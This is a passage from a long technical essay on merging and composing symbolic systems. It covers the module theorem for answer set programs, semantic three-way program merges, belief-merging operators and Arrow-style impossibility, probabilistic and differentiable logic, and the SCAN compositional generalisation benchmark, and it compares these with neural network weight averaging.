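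For Ana, the admission module has the input `cleared(ana)` and two stable models. Both contain the same atoms for her reading and fever, but one also contains `admit(ana)` and the other `cleared(ana)`. The discharge module has no inputs, and its only stable model contains `cleared(ana)`. To combine the modules, we pair each stable model of one with each stable model of the other and keep the pairs that agree on every atom visible to both modules. Only the pair in which both models contain `cleared(ana)` agrees, so Ana is cleared and not admitted.

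Seen this way, joining the programs withdrew no conclusion. The admission module amounts to the statement "admit Ana unless she has a clearance", which remains true after the union. The original program admitted Ana outright because it had no declared inputs. Clearance was therefore defined by the program's own rules, and since none of them derived `cleared(ana)`, it counted as false.

In symbols, the module theorem is

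SM(P₁ ⊔ P₂) = SM(P₁) ⋈ SM(P₂)

where SM stands for the set of stable models, ⊔ for the union of two modules and ⋈ for the matching of pairs just described. It holds under these conditions:

- no atom is an output of both modules;
- neither module mentions the other's hidden atoms;
- no positive loop crosses between the modules.

A positive loop is a circle of rules in which each conclusion depends on the next through a condition without `not`.

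The two-line program without a stable model meets all the conditions, because its circular dependency passes through a `not`. As a module with input q, `p :- not q.` has the stable models {p} and {q}. As a module with input p, `q :- p.` has { } and {p, q}. Each model of the first module disagrees with each model of the second about p or q, so by the theorem the union has no stable model. The modules' separate functions therefore determine the result exactly, but the combined program may still be useless because it has no stable model.

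The older splitting-set theorem, which Lifschitz and Hudson Turner published in 1994, covers only unions in which one program depends on the other but not vice versa. It applies to the discharge desk and the admission rule, but not to the p and q rules, which depend on each other. The main advance of the module theorem was to handle such cases.

### Why the loop condition is needed

The rule `p :- q.` can be treated as a module with input q, and `q :- p.` as a module with input p. Each module has the stable models { } and {p, q}, so matching their models allows both sets. But the union of the two programs has only the stable model { }, because p and q can be derived only from each other.

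Suppose two hospitals each accept any clearance that the other has issued. Matching would allow both to have cleared Ana even though no doctor at either has examined her. Each module treats the other's clearance as given, and matching does not check whether either clearance is ultimately supported by a fact.

Classical logic has no loop condition. Oikarinen and Janhunen note that classical theories always combine exactly under plain union, and the classical statements "if q then p" and "if p then q" together allow both p and q to be true. Logic programs need the condition because they require every conclusion to trace back to facts, which also makes a derivation worth checking.

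One can test the condition without running either program by drawing an arrow from each positive condition in a rule to the rule's conclusion, then looking for cycles that include outputs of both modules. Oikarinen and Janhunen built tools that split and join programs in this way and tested them on programs with up to millions of rules.

A programmer can use the same framework to check when it is safe to replace one module with another. Compare the single fact `a.` with the pair of rules `a :- b.` and `a :- not b.`. With b as an input, both versions make a true whether or not b is true. But if someone adds the rule `b :- a.`, the fact version has the stable model {a, b}, while the pair version has none. The pair forms a positive loop with the added rule, so the conditions exclude that union. Oikarinen and Janhunen prove that swapping equivalent modules doesn't change the visible behaviour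 of the whole program when the conditions hold for both versions. Averaging networks has no such guarantee, since replacing one network with a reordered copy can ruin the average.

### Two programs for the same decision

The condition on outputs excludes many merges that people want. If one hospital admits patients by `fever(X), not cleared(X)` and another by `fever(X), over_65(X)`, their programs both define `admit`, so the module theorem does not apply.

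Moura and Damásio (2014), in *Generalizing Modular Logic Programs*, show why matching stable models can fail when two programs share outputs. In their example, Alice wants to buy a car. Her friend Bob says that car 2 is expensive, and Charlie says that car 3 is. The union of their programs contains both warnings, which is the desired result. But Bob has no rule for car 3, so in his program's only stable model car 3 is not expensive, just as if he had denied it. Car 2 is not expensive in Charlie's model for the same reason. The two models disagree, so matching them produces no combined model.

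They call the theorem's conditions too restrictive in practice, especially for combining knowledge from several sources, and propose two operations that allow shared outputs. Alice needs both, because she wants to treat a car as expensive if either friend says so, but as safe only if two car magazines agree. They also show that the stable models alone don't hold enough information for the "either friend" version, so their method first adds the missing information to each module.

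In simple cases, renaming the outputs is enough. The hospitals can call them `admit_1` and `admit_2`, and a third module can contain `admit(X) :- admit_1(X).` and `admit(X) :- admit_2(X).` All the outputs now differ, so the theorem applies if the other conditions hold. However, someone has to decide that satisfying either hospital's policy is enough for admission, rather than requiring both. Contradictory sources require more such choices.

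### Merging two edited versions of an ordinary program

Programmers often need to combine two edited copies of the same program. They usually use a three-way merge tool, which compares both copies with the version they started from, called the base. Standard tools compare lines of text. They keep both edits if the programmers changed different lines, and report a conflict if they changed the same lines.

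Horwitz, Prins and Reps (1989), in *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*, give an example that a text-based tool fails to merge correctly. One programmer reversed two conditional statements in the first half of a short program. The other reversed two in the second half and swapped the halves. The tool returned the second programmer's version unchanged, so the first programmer's edit was lost. When they gave it the same files in a different order, it returned a program that never calculates one of its two results.

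Their own algorithm compares what the programs compute. In their running example, the base program adds up the numbers from 1 to 10:

```
sum := 0
x := 1
while x < 11 do
    sum := sum + x
    x := x + 1
end
```

Variant A also calculates the product of the numbers, in a new variable `prod`. Variant B adds the line `mean := sum / 10` after the loop. The algorithm merges them in five steps.

1. It draws a dependence graph for each of the three programs. Arrows run from each statement that sets a value to the statements that use it, and from each test to the statements it controls.
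2. It compares slices. The slice of a statement contains everything that the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. If a statement's slice in a variant differs from its slice in the base, the algorithm counts the statement as affected. In A, the affected points are the two lines that calculate `prod` and its final value. In B, they are the line that calculates `mean` and its final value.
3. It builds a merged graph from the slices of A's affected points, the slices of B's affected points, and the slices that are the same in all three programs.
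4. It tests for interference. Every affected point must have the same slice in the merged graph as in the variant it came from.
5. It turns the merged graph back into a program.

A and B pass the test. The merged program has one loop that updates both `sum` and `prod`, followed by the line that computes the mean. It gives a sum of 55, a product of 3,628,800 and a mean of 5.5.

Horwitz and colleagues state a theorem about every merge the algorithm accepts. Whenever the base and both variants finish running from the same starting values, the merged program does too. If A's final value for a variable differs from the base's, the merged program gives A's value, and the same holds for B. If all three agree, the merged program gives the value they share. The theorem covers all such starting values, not just tested ones. No comparable guarantee exists for averaged networks or added task vectors.

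### Why the algorithm must sometimes refuse

A third variant, C, adds a line inside the loop that adds an extra 1 to `sum` whenever `sum` exceeds 5. This raises the final sum from 55 to 63. Merging B with C would change the mean from B's 5.5 to 6.3. The slice of `mean` now contains a line that B lacks, so the algorithm reports interference and stops.

A programmer might well want 6.3, since it is one-tenth of the new sum. But the three programs don't show whether B's author meant "the mean of whatever `sum` contains" or "the mean of the numbers from 1 to 10". A program with two separate sums could give both 63 and 5.5, but the algorithm cannot produce one because it uses only statements that already occur in the three versions.

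The algorithm also rejects some harmless merges. No algorithm can decide in general whether an edit changes a program's behaviour, so this one treats every changed slice as a possible change in behaviour. Suppose one programmer rewrites `y := x + x` as `y := 2 * x`, while another changes how the program calculates `x`. Keeping both edits would be safe, but the algorithm rejects the merge because the slices differ.

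Some merged graphs do not correspond to any program. For example, suppose one variant sets `x` to 1 if a condition P holds and later copies `x` into `y`, while the other sets `x` to 2 under the same condition and later copies it into `z`. If both assignments are placed under a single test of P, the second overwrites the first, so no order gives `y` the value 1 and `z` the value 2. Checking whether a suitable order exists can take a very long time in the worst case, though Horwitz and colleagues expected hard cases to be rare.

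The paper's language was also far simpler than the ones programmers use. It had simple variables, assignments, conditionals and loops, but no procedures.

### When two correct fixes make a bug

*Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri, 2018) gives a small example of a failed text merge. Two developers notice that a result is too low by 1. Each fixes it by adding 1 to `x`, but in a different place. A standard merge tool finds no overlapping edits, so it keeps both without a warning and produces a program that adds 2.

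This is a semantic conflict, in which one developer's change unintentionally affects the behaviour of another's. Text tools can also report a conflict when a correct merge exists. Suppose a program sets `y` to 1 if `x` is positive and to 0 otherwise, when it should do the reverse. One developer fixes this by swapping the two results, and another by reversing the condition. Either version alone would be a correct merge, but applying both edits would restore the bug.

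Sousa and colleagues built SafeMerge, a tool that tries to prove that a finished merge is free of semantic conflicts. Its condition resembles the guarantee of Horwitz and colleagues. For every input and every output, the merged program must agree with any variant that differs from the base, or with the base if neither variant differs. A merge that adds 2 fails this test because both variants added 1. Either variant would pass if used unchanged as the merge, whereas the 1989 algorithm would not merge the two. On 52 real merges from GitHub, SafeMerge verified 75 per cent and found eleven real violations, some of which text-based tools had missed.

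Ji, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges*, found cases that SafeMerge misses. In one, the first developer adds a line that turns a flag off if it is on, and the second adds one that increases `x` by 1 if the flag is off. When the flag starts on, the base and both variants do not change `x`, but the merged program increases it. SafeMerge's published check accepted this merge because it examined only outputs that at least one variant had changed. SafeMerge also worked only when both developers had edited the same method, a named block of code. If one edit adds 1 in the method that sets `x` and the other adds 1 in the method that sets `y`, the value of `x + y` returned by a third method is 2 higher after the merge, and SafeMerge reports nothing.

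Ji and colleagues instead generated tests automatically and ran them on all the versions. On 389 three-way merges with known conflicts, their tool exposed 45. A failing test gives a developer a concrete case to look at, but passing tests prove much less than a successful verification.

Their most damaging criticism is that the condition can rule out a merge that both developers would want. Suppose a program calculates income as salary. One developer changes this to salary + stock and another to salary + rent. Both would want the merged program to calculate salary + stock + rent, but this agrees with neither variant, so it fails the condition.

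### Base plus changes in programs and networks

The sensible income calculation and the faulty double fix come from the same arithmetic:

base + (A − base) + (B − base)

For income this gives salary + stock + rent, and for the double fix it gives *x* + 1 + 1. Task arithmetic applies this formula to weights, and it succeeds and fails for similar reasons. In the urgency network, the task vectors (2, 0) and (0, 3) raise different weights, much as stock and rent are different sources of income. The vectors (2, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) both raise the weight for fever, so their sum counts fever twice, just as the text merge applies the same fix twice.

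SafeMerge's condition is also close to weight disentanglement. Both require the merged system to behave like a variant where only that variant's change matters, and like the base where neither change matters. Both therefore exclude some merges that people want, such as salary + stock + rent or a model that codes in Japanese.

A tool that merges programs can detect interference in advance and refuse to merge them, but adding task vectors always produces a network, however well or badly it works. Developers can test the merged network and reject it, much as Ji and colleagues tested merged programs, but they learn only about the cases they try.

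It would be hard to build a similar test for rejecting network merges, because a network's outputs depend on nearly all of its weights. In the urgency network, the score depends on both weights, so a test based on slices would reject the merge of (2, 0) and (0, 3), even though the merged network scores both patients correctly. In a large network, such a test would reject almost every merge. Slicing is useful for programs because most statements in a long program do not affect most of the others. When many statements do affect each other through shared variables, the program tools also reject merges more often.

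Refusing to merge also has a drawback, because the developer then has to do the work by hand. A merged network that is slightly wrong may still be good enough to use. A program with a bug may also work well on most inputs, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes the program's behaviour, since one duplicated line can disable a security check.

### Merge conflicts in current practice

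Most programmers still rely on merge tools that compare text. Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025) write in *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* that these tools cannot detect semantic conflicts. SMAT, a tool for Java programs, looks for such conflicts by generating and running tests, but it misses many, partly because its test generators are limited. Barbosa and colleagues extended SMAT with tests written by Code Llama 70B, a language model for programming.

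Other researchers use language models to resolve the conflicts that text tools do report. In *Merge-Bench*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) collected 7,938 conflicting passages from 1,439 GitHub projects and compared each model's solution with the developers' own. The best models resolved fewer than 60 per cent correctly, though this may understate their success because a different solution can also be correct. On Java programs, a model with 14 billion weights that Schesch and Ernst trained for this task beat three commercial models and came second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

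*LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (2026) compares language-model tools such as MergeGen with a method that searches through possible solutions. According to the paper, the vast majority of conflicts do not require developers to write new code, so a search through combinations of existing lines can often succeed. The language model did especially well when one version had much more content than the other. But it showed signs of overfitting, and it struggled with large inputs and non-English content, sometimes returning incomplete code or none. Developers may accept a plausible mistake more easily than an empty answer, which they will notice.

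Both studies examine conflicts that a tool has already flagged, so their results do not apply to merges like the double fix, which pass without a warning. Such merges need a verifier such as SafeMerge, which checks a finished merge the same way whether a person, a text tool or a language model produced it.

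## Merging rule bases that contradict each other

A tool that merges two edited programs can stop and leave any conflict for the developers to resolve. Someone who combines patient records from two hospitals often can't do that. If one hospital's knowledge base lists Ana as allergic to penicillin and the other's lists her as not allergic, perhaps nobody can tell which entry is wrong, and doctors still need the rest of both records.

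In classical logic the contradiction makes the rest useless, because a reasoner can derive any statement from it. Take "Ben has a fever", on which neither hospital has recorded anything:

1. Ana is allergic to penicillin. (first hospital)
2. Ana is allergic to penicillin or Ben has a fever. (from 1, since an "or" statement is true if either part is)
3. Ana is not allergic to penicillin. (second hospital)
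4. Ben has a fever. (from 2 and 3)

The same steps prove that Ben has no fever. Logicians call this explosion. *A General Approach to Belief Change in Answer Set Programming* (Delgrande, Schaub and colleagues, 2009) therefore defines the inconsistent belief set as the set of all formulas. By contrast, a logic program without a stable model gives no conclusions.

### Keeping the largest consistent parts

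In the early 1990s Chitta Baral and colleagues proposed a simple way to merge contradictory sources. Their method pools the statements from all the sources and finds every maximal consistent subset, which is a consistent selection that would become inconsistent if one added any other statement from the pool. It then accepts only what follows from all of these subsets. If the pool contains "Ana is allergic", "Ana is not allergic" and "Ben has a fever", there are two such subsets, each containing the statement about Ben and one of the statements about Ana. The merged base therefore includes Ben's fever and leaves open whether Ana is allergic.

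Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011) point out in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* that the result can depend on wording. Suppose one source holds *p* and *q* as separate statements, and another holds "not *p*". Both maximal consistent subsets contain *q*, so the merged base keeps it. If the first source had instead written the single statement "*p* and *q*", one subset would contain only that statement and the other only "not *p*". The merged base would then lose *q*, which neither source disputes.

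Pooling also discards the number of sources behind each statement. If nine hospitals record Ana's allergy and one denies it, the pool contains each statement once. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) describes later versions that keep only the subsets that best fit the sources, for instance those consistent with the most sources. Such a rule would keep the statement that Ana has the allergy.

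### Separate contexts

Cyc, a hand-built knowledge base of common sense that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, avoids many conflicts by dividing its statements among contexts, which its developers call microtheories. The statements within a context have to be consistent, but statements in different contexts may contradict each other. A context for Bram Stoker's novel can contain the statement that Dracula is a vampire, while one for the real world contains the statement that there are no vampires. A user poses each question within a context, and the reasoner uses only the statements from that context and from the more general ones it builds on.

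Contexts suit conflicts in which each side is correct in its own setting. Liberatore, in *Merging Locally Correct Knowledge Bases*, gives an example of two old schoolfriends. One knows that George got rich and moved to a Pacific island, and the other knows that George got rich illegally and is in jail. The island has no jail, so the statements conflict. Merging them as if they were about the same George would lead to the conclusion that he is either on the island or in jail, but there are two Georges and both friends are right. A similar conflict can arise when someone writes "water boils at 100 °C" and leaves out "at sea level".

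Restoring the missing condition or renaming one George removes the contradiction without losing any information. But the person doing the merge has to guess which correction applies, and the number of possible corrections grows quickly with the size of the bases. Some naming mistakes cause no contradiction. If the same man is called Teddy in one base and Bobby in the other, the union is consistent but lacks every conclusion that needs facts from both.

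Cyc's contexts also don't resolve the hospitals' disagreement. Each hospital's record can have its own context, but a doctor about to prescribe penicillin needs one answer.

### Belief merging

Konieczny and Pino Pérez tackled this remaining case in 2002, with a set of postulates for combining equally reliable sources. A merge may also have to satisfy a constraint that none of the sources can override, such as a law of physics or a hospital rule. In words, the postulates require that:

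- the result satisfies the constraint, and is consistent if the constraint is;
- if the sources and the constraint are consistent together, the result is simply all of them combined;
- rewording a source without changing its meaning makes no difference;
- a merge of two sources, each of which satisfies the constraint, is compatible with both or with neither;
- if two groups of sources, merged separately, leave some of the same possibilities open, merging everyone together leaves exactly those open;
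- if someone tightens the constraint and part of the old result is still allowed, the new result is that part.

The third postulate rules out the pooling method's wording problem. A theorem in the same work characterises the operators that satisfy all the postulates in terms of situations, which are assignments of true or false to every atom. An operator satisfies the postulates exactly when it ranks all situations from best to worst for each group of sources, in a way that treats the sources fairly, and returns the best ones that the constraint allows.

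The usual way to get such a ranking is by distance. The Hamming distance between two situations is the number of atoms on which they differ. A source's distance from a situation ω is the distance to the nearest situation that the source accepts:

*d*(ω, *K*) = min of *d*(ω, ω′) over all ω′ in which every statement of *K* is true

One then combines the distances to all the sources into one number and picks the situations where it is smallest.

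Suppose three records describe which drugs Ana received. Let *p* be "Ana received the first drug" and *q* be "Ana received the second". In two records, *p* and *q* are both true, and in the third, both are false.

| *p* | *q* | Distance to record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Total | Greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| true | false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| false | true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
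| false | false | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Minimising the total distance gives "*p* and *q*", the majority version. Minimising the greatest distance gives a tie between the two middle rows, so according to the merged base, Ana received exactly one of the drugs. This contradicts all three records, in which she received either both drugs or neither, perhaps because the nurses always give them together.

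Taking the greatest distance also violates one of the postulates. Suppose two sources hold *p* and one holds "not *p*". Whether *p* is true or false, some source is at distance 1, so this operator leaves *p* undecided. Merging one of the *p* sources by itself gives *p*, and merging the other two sources leaves *p* undecided. Both results allow *p*, so the fifth postulate requires the merge of all three to give *p*. A refinement called Gmax meets all the postulates. It compares the greatest distances first, then breaks ties by the next greatest, and so on. Here it gives *p*, because the distances are (1, 0, 0) if *p* is true and (1, 1, 0) if *p* is false, and the first list is smaller at the second position. In Ana's case it still gives "exactly one drug".

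### Compromises that nobody proposed

Whether such a result is acceptable depends on what is being merged. Konieczny and Pino Pérez use the example of four co-owners of a block of flats. Two want a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, whatever happens to the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase. The constraint is that building two or more of the three facilities raises the rent. Minimising the total distance gives all three facilities and a higher rent. Gmax gives either the tennis court or the car park, with no increase, which none had proposed but all might accept.

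For statements of fact, such a compromise can be false. Konieczny and Pino Pérez also mention doctors who propose different treatments, where choosing one treatment seems better than mixing them. Some operators guarantee this by returning only situations that at least one source accepts, whenever the constraint allows any of them. According to the paper, this is equivalent to a form of unanimity, in which whatever follows from every source also follows from the merged base. In Ana's case, such an operator has to preserve "both or neither".

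Condorcet's jury theorem gives a further reason to follow the majority on questions of fact. If each source is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of sources grows. With three sources that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. This calculation fails if the second hospital copied its record from the first. Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider the theorem's assumptions very restrictive. They cite a generalisation that favours the option most sources accept, and allows for more than two options and for sources that cannot decide between several.

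### The impossibility result

Merging looks like an election in which the sources vote on situations. Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, unless it makes one voter a dictator. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, prove a version for merging. Each source now supplies a full ranking of the situations by plausibility, with ties allowed, instead of only a list of those it accepts. An operator that satisfies a few basic postulates must have a dictator if it also meets three conditions:

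- Standard domain: a source may rank any three situations in any order.
- Pareto: the merged base never includes a possibility that all the sources reject in favour of another.
- Independence: the merged order of two situations depends only on how each source orders those two.

A dictator is a source whose strict preferences always prevail, so that the others can at most settle its ties.

Merging by distance is compatible with the theorem. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez consider operators that score each situation by its level in every source's ranking and combine the scores by a sum or a maximum. These operators meet the standard domain and Pareto conditions and have no dictator, so they must violate independence. For example, suppose scores are summed and one source ranks three diagnoses A, B, C in that order, giving them 2, 1 and 0 points. Another source puts B first, with 1 point, and the other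 two level at 0. A and B tie with 2 points each. If the second source then moves C up to second place, its scores become B 2, C 1 and A 0. B now beats A by 3 points to 2, although neither source has changed its order of A and B.

This is defensible because the second source now places A two steps below B, which arguably indicates a stronger preference. The theorem therefore rules out only fair merges that use nothing but the order of each pair. Distance-based operators avoid this limit because they also count steps, but the count depends on the vocabulary. If the drug records described the first drug with two atoms, "dose prepared" and "dose given", a disagreement about that drug would count twice, which can change the result.

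The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the three drug records, because each record only divides situations into accepted and rejected ones. Only 15 different consistent statements can be made about two atoms, and Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that such plain statements are too few to meet the standard domain condition.

Because merging resembles voting, sources can also gain by lying. Everaere and colleagues describe three friends who merge their holiday wishes by total distance. Marie would accept a long holiday at the seaside and in the mountains, a short one in the mountains, or staying at home. The merge allows a long seaside holiday, which she doesn't want. If she hides that she would accept any long holiday, the total distance for the seaside option rises from 1 to 2 and the merge no longer allows it. People who maintain databases may have similar motives to misreport.

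### Is there a path between two contradictory bases?

Contradictory bases can thus have a merger, despite what premise 3 of the argument suggests, and the choice of operator is open to inspection. Premise 3 concerns something more specific, which is whether one can move gradually from one base to the other. Suppose source A holds "*p* and *q*" and source B holds "neither". To interpolate, give A the weight 1 − λ and B the weight λ when adding up the distances:

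| Situation | Weighted total distance | Weighted total of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| both true | 2λ | 4λ |
| exactly one true | 1 | 1 |
| neither true | 2(1 − λ) | 4(1 − λ) |

With plain distances, the result is "both" until λ reaches ½ and "neither" after that. At exactly ½, all four situations tie, so the merged base contains no information about *p* or *q*. Squaring the distances favours compromise, so the result is "both" below ¼, "exactly one" between ¼ and ¾, and "neither" above ¾.

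The steps get smaller as the bases disagree on more atoms. If 100 atoms are all true in A and all false in B, the squared version at λ = 0.3 selects the situations that match B on 30 atoms. This is a kind of path, so premise 3 is too strong as it stands. However, the merged base doesn't specify which 30 atoms, and no single statement becomes 30 per cent false. Setting the weights also requires a common scale, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider reasonable for identical sensors but unrealistic in many cases where the sources are reasoning agents.

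Merging may also produce a result that the original kind of rule cannot express. *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (Creignou, Papini and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one base holds *a*, another holds *b*, and the constraint excludes having both. Merging by distance gives "exactly one of *a* and *b*". No set of Horn rules, which are if-then rules with at most one conclusion each, can express this, because a set that allows a situation where only *a* is true and another where only *b* is true must also allow the one where neither is true.

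The paper's remedies either allow that extra situation, leaving only the original constraint, or pick one of the two by a fixed order. Averaging two networks of the same shape always gives a third of that shape, so premise 1 has no equivalent for Horn rules under this kind of merging.

Delgrande and colleagues extend merging by distance to logic programs with negation. They measure distances between models that are more detailed than stable models, because two programs with the same stable models can behave differently once someone adds a rule. The method can now be applied to programs like the admission rules, but it still selects among separate models.

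### Adding numbers to the rules

These jumps could result from using symbols or from lacking adjustable numbers. Probabilistic logic programs can help distinguish between these explanations because they keep the symbols and add numbers. In ProbLog, a language for writing such programs, an author can put a probability in front of a fact or rule. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of all the combinations of facts and rules from which it follows.

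Recall the hospital that admits feverish patients unless a doctor has cleared them, and the one that admits feverish patients over 65. Each policy is a program containing both rules, with probability 1 for its own rule and 0 for the other's. Going 30 per cent of the way from the first to the second gives:

```
0.7::admit(X) :- fever(X), not cleared(X).
0.3::admit(X) :- fever(X), over_65(X).
```

A feverish patient under 65 without a clearance now has a 70 per cent chance of admission, and a cleared patient over 65 has a 30 per cent chance. Raising λ changes both figures smoothly, so a rule can be given a fractional weight such as 0.3.

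Averaging these programs can also produce one that does worse on some patients than either original, much as a network interpolated between two good ones can have a higher loss than both. An uncleared feverish patient over 65 meets both hospitals' admission policies, so either hospital would certainly admit her. In the averaged program, there is a 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 probability that neither rule applies, so her chance of admission falls to 79 per cent. At the midpoint between the two programs, it is 75 per cent.

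An author can avoid this by making a single random choice between the policies:

```
0.3::second_policy.
admit(X) :- fever(X), not cleared(X), not second_policy.
admit(X) :- fever(X), over_65(X), second_policy.
```

This program admits her with certainty and gives the other two patients the same probabilities as before, 70 and 30 per cent. It works like an ensemble that picks one member at random, and it must contain both policies in full.

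The same choice arises with the drug records. Averaging the three records atom by atom gives *p* and *q* a probability of 2/3 each. If the program treats them as independent facts, the probability that Ana received exactly one drug is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Averaging over whole situations instead gives 2/3 for both drugs, 1/3 for neither and 0 for exactly one, which preserves the records' agreement that Ana did not receive exactly one drug.

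Symbolic programs can therefore be interpolated if each rule has a probability, though this also brings the risks of averaging. It works only when the programs' rules can be matched. Here they could be, because each program could include the other's rule at probability 0 and both hospitals used the same names. If one hospital had written `pyrexia` for `fever`, averaging would have paired the wrong things, much as it does when two networks have their neurons in different orders. Names usually make matching easier for programs than for networks, but Liberatore's example of the two Georges shows that names can mislead.

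### Smooth versions of "and" and "or"

ProbLog keeps the laws of classical logic, since "*p* or not *p*" is true in every combination of facts and so has probability 1. In return, it may have to consider a huge number of combinations, which doubles with every uncertain fact. Differentiable logic avoids this by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and calculating the degree of a compound statement directly from its parts. Because the calculation is mostly smooth, the procedure that trains neural networks can also adjust the numbers in the rules. The best-known versions all define "not *a*" as 1 − *a*:

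| Version | *a* and *b* | *a* or *b* | "*a* and *a*" at *a* = ½ | "*a* or not *a*" at *a* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| product | *ab* | *a* + *b* − *ab* | ¼ | ¾ |
| minimum | min(*a*, *b*) | max(*a*, *b*) | ½ | ½ |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | min(1, *a* + *b*) | 0 | 1 |

In classical logic, "*a* and *a*" means the same as *a*, and "*a* or not *a*" is always true. The product version keeps neither law, the minimum version keeps only the first, and the Łukasiewicz version keeps only the second.

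A logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 cannot keep every classical law. Suppose that raising the degree of a part never lowers the degree of the whole, and that "*a* and true" and "*a* and *a*" both equal *a*. If *a* is the smaller of two degrees *a* and *b*, then "*a* and *b*" is at least "*a* and *a*" and at most "*a* and true". Both bounds equal *a*, so "and" must be the minimum. By the same reasoning, "or" must be the maximum. If "*a* and not *a*" must be 0 and "*a* or not *a*" must be 1, then the smaller of *a* and its negation is 0 and the larger is 1, so *a* cannot have an intermediate degree.

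The choice of version also affects training. Under the product version, a rule with ten conditions at ½ each has a degree of about 0.001. A small change in one condition changes the rule's degree by only about 0.002 times as much, so training makes little progress. The minimum version applies the whole correction to the weakest condition. In the Łukasiewicz version, two conditions whose degrees add up to less than 1 get no correction.

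Systems that combine rules with training can learn well when a person supplies the rules. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) recount in *Neurosymbolic Programming* that researchers around 1990 compiled hand-written rules into neural networks and then refined them with data. These networks needed less data than ordinary ones and tended to generalise better, although their practical impact was limited. DeepProbLog, a later extension of ProbLog, uses a neural network to supply the probabilities of some facts. It learned to recognise handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with the sum of their digits, because the program already contained the rule for addition.

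Learning the rules themselves is harder. With 20 possible conditions and up to three per rule, there are 1,350 candidate rules for a single conclusion, and about 37 trillion ways to choose five of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues call searching this rapidly growing space of program structures the fundamental challenge of the field. A learner may also have to train the numerical parameters of each structure it considers. Some methods let a neural network stand in for the unfinished part of a program during the search, which gives the learner a smooth function to work with, but they must still choose one structure for the finished program.

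### Discrete structure from continuous training

Training can also turn continuous weights into an almost symbolic solution. In *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, Wang and Wang (2025) study a two-layer network that learns addition in a finite system, such as the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They show that the loss depends on the weights only through certain averages. Each average is the mean, over all neurons, of the product of a few of each neuron's weights. The network solves the task perfectly if every average equals its required value, which is either 0 or 1, so training resembles a search for the right true-or-false values in a logic puzzle.

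Wang and Wang prove that training can push each average towards its 0 or 1 separately, but only under strong assumptions. The network must have in effect infinitely many neurons, its weights must start from a standard random distribution, and the training updates must treat all directions in the space of weights alike. Ordinary networks lack the last property unless someone designs it in. The network may also have perfect solutions of another form. Wang and Wang call their results "an idealized foundation". The theorem shows how symbolic structure could arise, but not how often it does.

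Such a solution would not make it safe to average the weights of two networks. Suppose one of the averages is the mean, over all neurons, of the product of three weights, and it should equal 1. Every neuron in network A has the weights (1, 1, 1) and every neuron in network B has (−1, −1, 1), so the mean is 1 in both. Averaging the weights gives (0, 0, 1), whose product is 0. Building a network from half of A's neurons and half of B's keeps the mean at 1, because the mean of the products doesn't depend on which network each neuron came from.

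## Using one learned step after another

Chaining leaves both systems unchanged, but the later step needs an input it can handle. This is harder than it looks for a network, because one step's output may be unlike anything in the next step's training data.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new combinations of steps that a system learned separately or in other combinations. Someone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can carry out "jump twice" without practice. A program can do so with two rules, in which square brackets stand for "the actions for":

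```
[x twice] = [x] [x]
[x and y] = [x] [y]
```

If [jump] is JUMP and [walk] is WALK, these rules turn "jump twice and walk" into JUMP JUMP WALK. They also work for longer commands, by induction. If the single words are right, and each rule gives the right actions whenever its parts are right, then commands that use one rule are right, so commands that use two are right, and so on until the computer runs out of time or memory. Mistakes also carry over, so a rule that repeats an action three times for "twice" gives the wrong actions for every command that uses it.

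A trained network comes with no such proof. Training fits it to a finite set of examples, and many functions that fit those examples give different outputs on other inputs. Only experiments can show whether the network has learned a procedure that works on new combinations.

### SCAN and the tests that followed

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a set of 20,910 such commands from 13 words and called it SCAN. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, the usual type for language at the time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. In each test, the best of 180 network designs did as follows:

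| Commands kept out of training | Accuracy on them (%) |
|---|---|
| a random fifth | 99.8 |
| every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| every combination that uses "turn left" | 90.3 |
| every combination that uses "jump" | 1.2 |

Both "jump" and "turn left" appeared in training as commands on their own, but the left-turn action also appeared in many combinations, because commands such as "walk left" produce it. The JUMP action appeared only by itself, which would explain the gap between the last two rows. In one network's activations, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 out of 1 to "look", while "jump" had a similarity of 0.15 to its nearest neighbour. A rule would have needed no combinations with "jump" in the training set. Adding eight raised accuracy on the others to 38 per cent, and adding 32 raised it to 88 per cent.

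When Lake and Baroni told the best network how many actions to produce, its accuracy was 96 per cent on commands with 24 actions and 23 per cent on those with 48. If it had made errors at a constant rate per action, it would have got about 92 per cent of the longer commands right. Its error rate per action therefore rose as the commands became less like those it was trained on.

Researchers disputed from the start how much this proved about neural networks in general. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reported that a convolutional network, a different architecture, got 69.2 per cent of the "jump" combinations right, although an error analysis found no sign that it had learned a subset of the rules.

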